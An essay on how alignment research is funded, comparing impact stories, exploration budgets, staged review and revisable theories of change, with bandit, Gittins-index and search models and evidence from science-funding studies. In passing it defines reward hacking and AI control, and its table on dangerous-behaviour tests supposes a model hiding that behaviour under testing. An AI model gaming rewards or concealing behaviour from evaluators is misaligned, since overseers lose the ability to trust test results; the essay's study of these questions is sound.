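# Exploration budgets, staged review and revisable theories of change in alignment research funding

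## What lies between demanding an impact story and never asking for one?

AI alignment research tries to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and that keep doing so when they become more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of a wider field called AI safety, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned this worry into a technical agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that its designers did not want, and scalable oversight, in which people have to supervise a system whose work is too plentiful or too hard for them to check. Much of today's work is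 in areas such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and AI control, which tries to limit the harm a misbehaving model can do. *PSA*, a forum post by two safety researchers, points out that most of this work bears on superintelligent AI only indirectly.

Philanthropic funds, governments and AI companies pay for alignment research. The best-known philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out where a dollar or a career does the most good, and that has heavily influenced AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute makes grants for alignment work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ alignment researchers and give them compute, the chips and electricity needed to run experiments. It is hard to say how much. The mathematical model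 in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a leading lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and half for research on stronger models.

None of these funders can see how much their money reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control, given that it has not happened yet. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers that rate. Researchers cannot test for loss of control directly, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes, and they struggle to identify which observable features of AI systems would indicate it. Alignment funders therefore have no equivalent of the trial result that a funder of cancer drugs eventually gets. They get papers, citations and perhaps a tool that some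 company adopts, but work that does nothing for safety can produce all of these. Many funders instead ask for an argument that the research will improve safety.

### What a theory of change looks like

The argument usually takes the form of a theory of change, which sets out the steps from an activity to its intended outcome and the assumption behind each step. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez gave a short example in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), an essay about slowing AI development so that alignment researchers have longer to work. Their example concerned a project, led by the researcher Beth Barnes, to build tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models.

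| Step | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Researchers build a test for dangerous behaviour | The behaviour shows up under test conditions, and the model does not hide it |
| An AI company runs the test on its most advanced model | The company has a reason to run it, and does so before release |
| The test turns up something alarming and the company delays the release | The evidence persuades the people who decide, in spite of commercial pressure |
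| Alignment researchers get more time | Less careful competitors do not use the delay to overtake |

The steps come from Larsen and colleagues, and the assumptions are ones a sceptical funder might add. Larsen and colleagues do, however, discuss the worry about competitors.

Suppose the funder gives each step a 70 percent chance of working if the step before it has worked. The whole chain then has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, chance of working. These numbers are invented, but the main reason to write the chain down is that the arithmetic shows how a plan can sound likely at every step and still probably fail. It also shows where more effort would help, since raising any one step to 90 percent would raise the total to about 31 percent.

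An impact story is a short theory of change for one project, in which a researcher explains to a funder or manager how the work would make advanced AI safer. Impact scrutiny means judging research by that story, before funding or during the work. Undirected research is work that people choose for what it may reveal, without having to provide an impact story.

Suppose a researcher wants six months' pay to study how language models represent their own uncertainty. Models sometimes sound sure when they are wrong, and she wants to know whether anything inside the model reflects uncertainty in those cases. She is good at this kind of work but has no impact story.

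### The case for always asking, and for never asking

If the funder always asks for an impact story, the researcher has to write one or go without the money. *The Field of AI Alignment* gives the best argument for this rule, which concerns selection effects. It is very hard to measure whether a researcher's work improves humanity's chances of survival, but anyone can see progress on something, so rewards follow visible progress. Across a whole field, this leads most people to work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. There is some evidence that researchers know this. *Science advances one funeral at a time* describes alignment researchers who drift towards established areas for the sake of their careers, and in its poll of them, most did not think such approaches would solve the core problems in time. Requiring an impact story counters this drift, because somebody has to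 state how the work would reduce the risk, a link that nobody would otherwise check. Without that requirement, the uncertainty project could produce an impressive, well-cited result about language models without reducing the risk at all.

A funder who never asks for an impact story judges a researcher on her question, method and record. The case for doing this rests on how discoveries tend to happen. Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but wanted more work on many of them, because research mostly advances by building on ideas that look unpromising. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's, and computer science came out of a dry dispute over the foundations of mathematics. A funder who had demanded an impact story from the people in that dispute would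 have got an invented one, or none. Impact stories are also easy to invent. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the future could go in so many ways that anyone with an incentive can find a version in which their own work matters. One of its examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. A senior researcher there gave a safety reason for it, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI development.

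The history of science is weaker evidence than it looks. One reader who replied to *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* would bet that a lot of garbage also looked like garbage at first. The reader's stronger objection was that many odd ideas in history turned out to solve some important problem, but alignment needs ideas that solve one particular problem.

WebGPT is a difficult case for both sides. It had an impact story that convinced the people who heard it. A defender of always asking can answer that nobody made the team write out the steps, and that a line reading "this does not speed up AI development" might have drawn attention to the problem. But *What just happened?* also records people arguing that faster progress now would mean slower, safer progress later, so a motivated writer could have justified that line too. The drift towards established areas also has a second possible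 explanation. A funder who insists on a convincing impact story may be adding to it, because such stories are easiest to write in areas where other people have already rehearsed them.

### Three separate questions

Always demanding an impact story combines three rules. All funding requires a story, the researcher must provide it before funding starts, and they must then stick to it. A funder can relax any one of these rules without changing the others.

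| Arrangement | Which money is exempt? | When is the answer due? | How binding is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | None | Before funding | Fully |
| Exploration budget | A reserved share | Before funding, outside that share | Fully, outside that share |
| Staged review | None | When the project wants to grow | Fully, from then on |
| Revisable theory of change | None | Before funding | Open to revision |
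| Never asking | All of it | Never | Does not arise |

An **exploration budget** is a share of money, staff time or compute reserved for undirected research. It normally needs a ring-fence, a rule against spending the reserved share on anything else, because otherwise in a tight year the money will go to the project with the persuasive story. If a fund has $10 million and reserves a tenth, and a six-month grant costs $80,000, the reserve pays for twelve such grants. The uncertainty project then competes for one of them only against other undirected proposals, not against a project with a four-step plan for preventing catastrophe.

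The argument for the reserve is that people rely too heavily on the best option they already know. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why inventions succeed when they do, makes this claim about research and development generally. It concludes that a field does better when some of its members keep taking long shots, even if doing so is a poor bet for each of them.

In forum debates, some alignment researchers argue that a good portion of researchers in the field, though not all, should follow their curiosity without a specific theory of change. They cite Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought that scientists advance partly because they pick puzzles they expect to be able to solve rather than the ones society most urgently wants solved. They usually add that curiosity is a good enough reason for harmless work, but that a project likely to make AI systems much more capable should still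 need a theory of change, much as a virologist who wants to make a virus more dangerous should have to explain why. The uncertainty project probably meets this condition, though a model that can detect its own uncertainty is also a better product.

What an exploration budget leaves open is month seven. She could apply to the reserve again, and then again, and never meet the question.

Under staged review, the funder releases money in parts and decides before each part whether to continue, change or stop. Each decision point, with its criteria, is called a gate, and the part of the grant that a researcher receives after passing it is called a tranche. For the uncertainty project, the funder pays the $80,000 without asking for an impact story. Six months later, the researcher asks for two more years and two engineers, at a cost of perhaps $1 million, and now she has to explain how the work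 bears on risk. She can do this because she has learned whether a signal of doubt exists inside the model and whether anyone can read it reliably. That is most of what an honest impact story would need, and she could only have guessed at it in the beginning.

A free period like hers, with a length fixed in advance and a review at the end, is called a time-box. People who accept the principle still disagree about the length, and the dispute over Google DeepMind's interpretability strategy is partly about this. Even when the length is right, a researcher who knows the review is coming may spend month five on whatever will be easiest to defend in month six.

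**Revisable theory of change.** The funder asks for an impact story at the start but treats it as a hypothesis. Of the three arrangements, this one gives the applicant the least initial freedom, because she needs a story to apply. She might write that a model's internal uncertainty sometimes differs from the confidence expressed in its output, and that overseers could learn to read that uncertainty and use it to catch false statements. She also states the assumption she trusts least, which is that the internal signal tracks whether a statement is true rather than, for example, how rare its words are.

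In the third month she finds that it tracks rare words. If her story were binding, she would have failed and would have a reason to keep quiet about it. Because it is revisable, she strikes out the step, says what has replaced it or admits that nothing has, and decides with the funder whether to go on. But a story that its author can always amend can never be shown to be wrong, so the arrangement only means something if she says beforehand what result would count against her.

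These arrangements can be used separately or together. A foundation can award five-year fellowships from a reserved share without any gates. A company can put every project through gates, and a fund can require a draft theory of change from each applicant while expecting half the drafts to change. A fund might also combine them by paying for the uncertainty project out of its reserve, setting a six-month time-box, and then asking the researcher for a draft theory of change that she may revise at later gates. She could start without an impact story but would need one before her funding reached a million dollars.

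If the first review comes early and the impact story given there is binding, the researcher has to commit when she knows least, and the fund is again close to always asking for an impact story.

### Asking only for a plausible link

A weaker rule asks everyone for an impact story but accepts a very modest one. In the replies to *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a second reader answered the wager about garbage by proposing that an idea should at least have "a plausible story on reducing x-risk" (existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), since nobody should expect a marketing programme for Oreos to solve alignment. The uncertainty project can meet this minimum in one sentence, without a chain of steps or any probabilities: people who oversee an AI system need to know when it is unsure.

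Shimi is close to this position, although his essay makes the best case for not asking for an impact story. He thought none of the approaches he praised was good enough on its own, but he stressed that the people behind them all understood the basic problems of alignment. By that standard, a funder would assess the applicant rather than the project, which may be more workable because a funder can find out in an hour's conversation whether an applicant understands the problem.

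The rule does little beyond keeping out irrelevant work. It cannot rank two proposals that both pass, and one reader who replied to the suggestion had no clear idea what researchers should aim for beyond meeting it. Both a "full alignment solution" and "wacky long-shots" seemed to that reader like the wrong target. Alignment funders differ in how much more their application forms require. WebGPT would have passed the rule, which is a good reason to ask for more when a project could make models more capable.

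## How much of a research budget should go to exploration?

The fund in the example above reserved a tenth of its money for undirected research, but nobody gave a reason for choosing that fraction. The argument for having a reserve would support a twentieth or a half equally well, so a funder who accepts it still has to decide how large the reserve should be.

Since at least the 1950s, statisticians have studied the choice between trying options of unknown value and using the best option known so far, which they call the explore–exploit trade-off. Their standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, each with its own unknown odds, and pulls one lever at a time. Each pull gives the gambler a payout and some information about that machine. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives research as one use of the model, with a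 researcher who has to divide her time among her favourite open problems. For a funder, each machine is a research agenda, each pull is a year's funding, and the payout is the good that the research does. The model assumes that the funder sees this payout.

### Two agendas and a time horizon

A fund can put each period's budget into one of two agendas. The known agenda yields 1 unit of value a period. The new one has a 10% chance of yielding 5 units every period and otherwise yields nothing, and funding it for one period reveals which. The new agenda's average yield is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units a period, so a fund that always picks the agenda with the higher average will never try it.

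The trial has an expected loss of 0.5 in its first period, because the fund gives up 1 unit and gets 0.5 on average. But there is a one in ten chance that the fund discovers an agenda that yields 4 units more per period than the old one, which it can use in every remaining period. This adds an expected 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for each later period. The trial therefore loses 0.1 on average over two periods in total and gains 0.3 over three, so it is worthwhile if the fund has at least three periods.

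A new agenda that is less likely to work needs a longer horizon to justify a trial. If its chance of working is only 0.02, the trial loses an expected 0.9 at first and gains an expected 0.08 in each later period, so it is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least 13 periods.

These trials use the whole budget, but few real trials do. If a tenth of one period's budget is enough to find out whether the 0.02 agenda works, the fund gives up 0.09 to run the trial, and a success still redirects all its later spending. The trial is then worth running at a horizon of 3 periods or more, instead of 13. I think this is the best argument for a modest exploration budget, but it applies only where a small trial can produce evidence, and some research produces none until a full team has worked on it for years.

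Extending the example from one trial to many shows what share of the budget should go to exploration. Suppose the fund has an endless supply of unrelated new agendas, each with the same 0.1 chance of yielding 5, and again puts each period's whole budget into one agenda. Its best plan is to keep trying new agendas until one works or only two periods are left.

| Periods available | Most trials worth running | Average share of periods spent on trials |
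|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 6 | 59% |
| 20 | 18 | 42% |
| 50 | 48 | 20% |
| 100 | 98 | 10% |

A fund with very little time should not explore, a fund with eight periods should explore for more than half of them, and a fund with a hundred periods needs about ten trials on average and can exploit what it finds for the other ninety. Spending a tenth of the budget on exploration is therefore right for the fund with a hundred periods but far too little for the fund with eight. The funds that explore should spend their whole budget on it at first and then stop, rather than spend a constant share each year. A permanent exploration reserve needs a further justification, such as new agendas continuing to appear or old ones ceasing to be useful.

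### What a trial is worth

The 0.4 in the example is a value of information: how much better a funder expects a later decision to be because of what a trial reveals. Health economists use this idea to decide which medical studies to pay for. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, distinguish the value of removing all uncertainty from the value of one particular study. The first of these, the expected value of perfect information, is

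EVPI = E[ max over a of B(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ B(a, θ) ]

Here a is the option the funder chooses, θ is what the funder does not know, B is the benefit, and E is an average over the possible values of θ. On the left, the funder chooses after learning θ, and on the right, it has to choose without knowing θ. In the example, a fund that knew the truth would get 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4. A fund that had to choose without knowing it would get 1, so the difference is 0.4 a period.

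No study can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* therefore treats a positive value as necessary for running a new trial. The paper applies the formula to trials of alcohol programmes for HIV patients in East Africa.

A real study gives the funder a result x that is only a clue to θ. Its value, the expected value of sample information, is

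EVSI = E over x of [ max over a of E( B(a, θ) given x ) ] − max over a of E[ B(a, θ) ]

The funder then subtracts the cost of the study. If no possible result would change what the funder does next, the formula's two terms are equal and the study has no value for that decision, even if it sounds interesting and teaches a lot.

### Noisy, slow and correlated trials

In the example, the trial always shows correctly whether the new agenda works. Suppose instead that the fund can't observe the payoff and sees only a result, which looks good 80 percent of the time if the agenda works and 20 percent if it does not. A good-looking result raises the chance that the agenda works from 10 percent to about 31 percent. The fund should then switch, because 0.31 × 5 is more than 1, but it will often switch to something worthless. If the fund learns nothing further, the trial's expected gain per later period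 falls from 0.4 to 0.14, and the trial is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least 5 periods.

The case for trying the 0.02 agenda is much weaker. A promising result raises its chances to less than 8 percent, which does not justify switching, so a single trial of this kind is not worthwhile at any horizon. A fund that tried again after one promising result, and switched only after two in a row, would need a horizon of nearly ninety periods for the trials to be worthwhile.

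For the agenda with a 0.1 chance of working, a good-looking result justifies switching only if an agenda that works is more than 2.25 times as likely to produce it as one that does not. For the agenda with a 0.02 chance, the ratio must exceed 12.25.

The horizon needed to justify a trial grows in proportion to the trial's length. When a trial takes three periods, the agenda with a 0.1 chance needs a horizon of at least 7 periods to be worth trying, and the one with a 0.02 chance needs at least 37.

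When research agendas are correlated, a result on one is also evidence about the others. The $1 million reserve described earlier pays for twelve small grants. If each grant tests an unrelated idea with a 10 percent chance of working, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one works. If all twelve rest on the same assumption, so that they work or fail together, the chance is still 10 percent and eleven of the grants add no new information. A funder who measures exploration by the number of grants will therefore overestimate it when the grants share assumptions. Correlation can also make a trial more valuable, because one inexpensive test of a shared assumption may settle the question for a dozen projects.

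### Ranking many agendas

With fifty agendas at different stages, a fund would seem to need a plan for every possible sequence of grants and results. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that it does not. For each agenda, the fund calculates one number from facts about that agenda alone, and then always backs the agenda with the highest number. Statisticians call this number the Gittins index:

index = the highest achievable value of (expected discounted reward until stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time until stopping)

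Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain an agenda's index as the guaranteed yield that would leave the funder indifferent between that guarantee and the uncertain agenda. The funder chooses the rule for when to stop funding the agenda, and discounting means that each period counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.

Suppose the new agenda has a 0.1 chance of yielding 5 in every period, and each period counts for 0.9 of the one before. That yield is worth 50 in total, so the expected reward is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The fund stops after one period nine times in ten and otherwise never stops, so the expected discounted time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The index is 5 ÷ 1.9, or about 2.6. This is more than five times the agenda's average yield, so the fund should try the agenda even if the known one yields 2.5. With a 0.02 chance, the index is only 0.85, and the fund should stay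 with the known agenda. If each period instead counts for 0.95 of the one before, the index rises to 1.45 and the fund should try the new agenda.

Weber gives a table of indices for options that either succeed or fail on each attempt, again with a discount of 0.9. An untested option, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, has an index of 0.70. A funder should therefore prefer it to an option that is known to succeed 69 percent of the time. In the same table, an option that has worked once in three attempts ranks slightly above one that has worked five times in eleven, despite its worse record, because there is more left to learn about it.

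*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, when payoffs have bell-curve noise, the index approaches the highest plausible value of an option's average payoff as the funder becomes more patient. A very patient funder can therefore back whichever agenda could plausibly turn out best. According to the paper, this shortcut can waste money on exploration when results are very noisy and time is short. Alignment research fits both conditions fairly well.

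Gittins's theorem also holds only if the fund works on one agenda at a time, the others stay unchanged in the meantime, and results on one agenda carry no information about the rest. The fund must also know the odds at the start, such as the 0.1 in the example, and see the payoffs as they arrive. Scully and Terenin call the theorem fragile, though they add that comparing each option with a sure one often remains a good guide when these conditions fail. An alignment funder meets almost none of the conditions. AI companies and other funders continue to develop the agendas it ignores, and nobody can say whether a new agenda's chance is 0.1 or 0.001.

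#### When only the best result counts

A bandit pays out during the exploration. Sometimes, however, a funder searches through several approaches and will use only the best one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, modelled this as a set of closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a reward x, whose odds the searcher knows in advance, and at the end the searcher keeps only the largest reward. Each box has a reservation price z, which in the simplest case solves

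c = E[ max(x − z, 0) ]

Each box has a value z, which is how large the best reward found so far must be for opening that box to stop being worthwhile. The rule is to open the closed box with the highest z next, and to stop when the best reward found is higher than the z of every closed box.

Weitzman's own example was a research department with two candidate technologies. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The department should still develop omega first, even though alpha looks better on every usual measure. Their reservation prices, which include the cost of waiting, are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. The department can skip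 alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop it if omega fails.

The result is memorable, but the difference is small. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 in total, less than 1 percent more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha. Starting with alpha would be worth more if alpha had better odds or omega were slower.

Long shots can go first because a project's worst possible outcomes do not affect z. A project that fails badly is no worse than one that fails mildly, because the searcher uses neither. This assumption is poor when a failed project can do harm, as WebGPT arguably did.

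Even without harm, long shots do not always go first. If a box contains R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and there is no discounting, then z = R − c/p. Of two boxes with the same expected gain, the one with the lower p has the higher z, because its prize must be larger. But if every box contains the same prize, the searcher should start with the box with the highest chance of success per dollar, and long shots go last. Alignment funders disagree about which case they face. The reader who objected that alignment needs ideas that solve one particular problem was in effect describing boxes with the same prize. In this model, a long shot deserves priority only if it would solve more of the problem than the safer project.

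Weitzman acknowledged several omissions, including correlated results, parallel projects, a fixed deadline and the option of abandoning a project halfway. In his example, if the department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied a searcher who may also take a box without opening it, as a funder does when it scales up a project without a pilot. That option can also change both the best order and when to stop.

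### The case for spending more than half

Some effective altruists have used this kind of reasoning to estimate what share of resources should generally go to exploration. In the boldest attempt, from 2022, the analyst concluded that individuals and the community as a whole should spend more than half of their effort looking for new projects. The analyst estimated that the movement was then putting 9 to 12 percent of its resources into comparing causes. The analyst gave the conclusion a 45 percent chance of being true, but only a 20 percent chance of being true for roughly the reason in the model.

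That reason is that a few projects do vastly more good than the rest. A simplified version of the argument shows how much depends on this. Let project values follow a Pareto distribution, the kind that economists use for large fortunes, with a tail index α. The smaller α is, the more extreme the best projects are. If a fund looks at n projects, the best of them typically has a value proportional to n^(1/α). A fund that spends a share s on searching and the rest on the best project it finds gets a total value proportional to

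s^(1/α) × (1 − s)

which is highest when s = 1/(1 + α). With α = 3 the fund should spend a quarter of its money on searching, with α = 2 a third, and with α = 1 a half. A share above half requires α to be below 1, and a Pareto distribution with so heavy a tail has an infinite average. No real project has infinite value, so the formula can hold only up to some limit, and the answer depends on where that limit is.

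Under a log-normal distribution, whose tail is long but thinner than a Pareto distribution's, the best share of the budget to spend on exploration falls as the fund looks through more projects. The analyst thought the Pareto case somewhat more likely but conceded that leaving out the log-normal case exaggerates the importance of exploration.

A related recommendation covers projects that the funder already knows about. If k projects are equally promising and unrelated, the funder should divide its effort into k + 1 equal parts, using one part to evaluate each project and the last to carry out the best one. With nine projects, nine tenths of the effort goes to evaluation. This assumes that evaluation can identify the project that would turn out best, which the analyst admitted is quite unrealistic. For projects whose values are strongly correlated, the recommended share for evaluation is lower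 but still large.

I would not use any of these figures for alignment. The analysis ignores projects that do harm and mostly ignores diminishing returns, and alignment funders already struggle with the difficulty of evaluation. It also treats each explorer as if nobody else were exploring. Published discoveries help everyone, so the field has a reason to explore more, but each funder also has a reason to explore less because it can wait for others to pay for the trials.

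### From one funder to a research community

Philosophers of science have studied how a research community should divide itself between approaches. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) starts from the observation that a community can do badly even if each member makes a sensible choice. The following example has the structure of Kitcher's, with invented numbers. Suppose ten researchers face one problem and two methods, only one of which can be right. If n people work on a method, it succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for the first method and 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for the second.

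If all ten people choose the more promising method, the community has a 60 percent chance of solving the problem. If they split five and five, or six and four, the chance rises to 87 percent, because a tenth person working on the same method adds almost nothing. The less promising method should therefore get 40 or 50 percent of the people, even though it is only half as likely to be right.

Researchers can divide themselves between methods without a planner. If everyone on the successful method shares a prize, some will join the smaller team for better odds of a large share. In this example they settle at seven and three, with an 86 percent chance of success. Kitcher concluded that less than noble motives can serve science well. Michael Strevens refined the point in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that giving all the credit to the first discoverer divides labour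 efficiently where a second success adds little to the first.

Both arguments assume a prize that goes to whoever is right. In alignment, the rewards go to visible progress, as defenders of impact scrutiny complain. Researchers who compete for citations may still spread out, but across topics that earn citations. An exploration budget could replace the missing incentive by paying people to join the small team, if the funder can tell a neglected method from a hopeless one.

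Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) applies the bandit problem to a community of scientists. His simulated scientists choose between two treatments, share their results with their neighbours in a network, and always use the treatment that currently looks better. When everyone sees everyone else's results, an early run of bad luck can make the whole community abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learn more slowly but more often reach the right answer, because some members keep using the unpopular treatment long enough. Stubborn scientists have a similar effect. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected can stay divided for too long.

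*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that the benefit of fewer connections largely disappears unless learning is hard, meaning that the community is small, each experiment collects little data, and the two treatments differ only slightly. Alignment research looks like a hard case because it has few people and weak evidence. But that is a judgement, and a funder who wants to protect minority agendas on these grounds has to defend it.

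None of these models includes a funder. Shahar Avin added one in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. His simulated researchers move around a landscape of possible projects, where height represents the importance of the results, and a central body decides who gets money. On large landscapes, funding that included a lottery did significantly better than peer review. Reviewers judge proposals by what the community already knows, so they favor the explored part of the landscape, while a lottery sometimes funds projects outside it. The advantage depends on the landscape's size, because there is less to miss on a small one. A fund could easily do something similar by rejecting the clearly bad proposals and drawing lots among the rest. It would still need a separate check for dangerous projects, since a lottery is as likely to pick those as any others.

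A much larger simulation casts some doubt on sending researchers into distant topics. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate over 40,000 researchers in 61 worlds, with peer review, grants, and researchers who drop out when their money runs out. It compared "explorers", who move into distant topics, with "cautious explorers", who try new topics close to their expertise, and "exploiters", who continue with what they know.

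| | Explorers | Cautious explorers | Exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 29.8% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Chance of a high-impact paper | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Still active in year 10 | 41.1% | about 53% | about 53% |

Worlds full of bold explorers began with a wide range of topics, but the range narrowed as the people working on unusual topics left. Over ten years, these worlds were less diverse than worlds full of cautious explorers. The gap was 0.156 on a scale that runs to 9, so it is better evidence that boldness didn't increase diversity than that it reduced it. Jin and colleagues conclude that policies that encourage exploration should also help exploratory researchers stay in the field. For a reserve, this favours fewer, longer grants over many short ones, at least if recipients must later compete for ordinary funding on their publication record.

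Success in this simulation means acceptance, citations and grants, so an explorer who found something true and important that reviewers disliked would count as a failure. The simulation is therefore much more informative about what happens to careers under existing incentives than about how much exploration a field needs.

### Why no model gives a percentage for alignment

An example from medicine shows what a funder needs to calculate whether research is worth its cost. In *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025) compared 24 possible trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off. Four experts estimated how well the programme might work. The team then simulated 3,000 possible results for each trial design and valued a year of life in good health at £20,000. Twelve designs were worth more than they would cost. The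 best one would follow 2,000 people for two years, at a cost of about £2.6 million.

An alignment fund could also ask four experts for their odds. It has no equivalent of the year of healthy life, but it could invent a unit, such as a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. It would still lack the trial result. The gambler in the bandit model sees every payout and updates the odds, whereas an alignment funder receives a paper, which doesn't show how much the research reduced the chance of catastrophe.

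A paper is a noisy signal, so the value of a trial depends on how much more likely an impressive paper is to come from an agenda that reduces risk than from one that does not. If it is more than 2.25 times as likely, a fund with many agendas to try and a horizon of eight periods may do best to spend around half its budget on trials. When the ratio is 2.25 or lower, a single trial cannot justify a change of agenda and has no value for that decision, even with a horizon of a thousand periods. Nobody has measured this ratio for any kind of alignment research, and reasonable guesses fall on both sides of the threshold.

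Funders can raise the ratio by checking the visible steps between a project and its payoff. In the uncertainty project, for example, they can check whether the internal signal exists. If every useful agenda passes a check and half of the useless ones fail it, a useful agenda is twice as likely to pass. That ratio of 2 is just short of 2.25, but two independent checks of this kind give a ratio of 4.

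## What has ring-fenced money for undirected research produced?

Alignment funders have no formula for how much to reserve for undirected research, but funders in other fields have kept such reserves for decades, and economists have studied a few of them closely. The most detailed evidence comes from American biomedicine. It suggests that excellent scientists use long, flexible funding well, but it is much weaker on whether the same money would have produced less under ordinary rules.

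### Setting up a ring-fence

The funder first decides how much to reserve, and whether to set it as a share of the fund or a fixed sum. If the $10 million fund in the earlier example shrinks to $6 million, a reserved tenth falls from $1 million to $600,000. A fixed reserve of $1 million becomes a sixth of the fund, leaving $400,000 less for the other grantees than a reserved tenth would.

It matters more whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum. Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation allowed its programme officers to spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which they could award without outside review. They used well under 1 percent. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander found in *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes* (2013) that some of the grants had led to transformative research, so it is unlikely that the officers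 had nothing worth funding. But a maximum allows officers to spend nothing on exploration, whereas a minimum requires somebody to account for the unspent money.

Funders must then choose recipients without relying on impact stories. They usually use track record instead, which is quick to check but favours people with established careers, and a young field like alignment has few of them. Some funders rely on nomination. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, has given each university a small number of slots to nominate its own scientists. This spares most people from writing applications, but it misses anyone the nominators do not know or do not like.

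A lottery avoids that problem. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one to award its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. Reviewers check only that an idea is viable and could be transformative, and the council then picks at random from the proposals that pass. *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (Liu et al., 2020) reports that 63 percent of applicants who responded to a survey favoured a lottery for these grants and 25 percent opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40 percent were in favour and 37 percent against.

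Long contracts also protect the reserve in a bad year better than promises do. Suppose the fund spends its reserve on five-year fellowships, a fifth of which end each year. In a bad year it could decline to replace the departing fellows, but it could not cut the other four fifths without breaking its agreements. With one-year grants, it could close the whole reserve within twelve months.

### Why early failure should cost a researcher little

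Researchers with reserved money may still play safe if they expect to lose it after a failure. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out what kind of contract would stop them from playing safe. He modelled an employer and an employee, but the model applies equally well to a funder and a researcher.

The researcher works for two periods. In each, she can use a known method, try a new one or shirk, and the funder sees only whether she succeeds. In Manso's numerical example, the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 30 percent chance at first, but its estimated chance rises to 70 percent if it works once. Shirking succeeds 25 percent of the time, by luck. Suppose also that either method takes one unit of effort and shirking takes none.

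If the funder pays by results, it must offer 4 units per success to stop the researcher from shirking. At that rate, she earns an average of 4 units by using the known method twice and 3.44 units by trying the new one first, so she never tries the new one. The cheapest contract that makes her willing to explore is quite different.

| First period, second period | Pay by results | Pay for exploration |
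|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 13.33 |
| Success, failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 4 | 4.67 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.67 |

Under the second contract, a researcher who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. This is because an early success most likely came from the known method, so rewarding it would encourage her to use that method. An early failure is more likely if she tried something new, so the funder pays a little for it. That payment would also encourage shirking, since shirkers fail most often. The funder therefore offers a large prize for two successes to keep researchers working. The prize alone would not lead her to explore, because the known method is slightly more likely to produce two successes (25 percent against 21 percent).

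In this example, a funder that explores pays 4.67 on average instead of 4 and gets 0.86 successes over the two periods instead of 1. As in the earlier examples, whether this is worthwhile depends on the horizon. If the funder can keep using whichever method turned out better, five periods are enough to make up the lost successes.

Manso's result about commitment matters most for a ring-fence. If the funder can offer only one-period contracts, such as a fellowship that comes up for renewal every year, it cannot promise in the first period to reward what happens in the second. With the numbers above, a series of such contracts could get the researcher to explore only if the new method took less than about 28 percent of the effort of the known one.

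The threat of ending the grant discourages shirking, but it also pushes the researcher towards the method least likely to fail. Where the second effect is larger, the funder does best to commit in advance to keeping researchers it will later be tempted to drop. The researcher also needs prompt feedback, since exploring is pointless if she can't tell when to go back to the known method.

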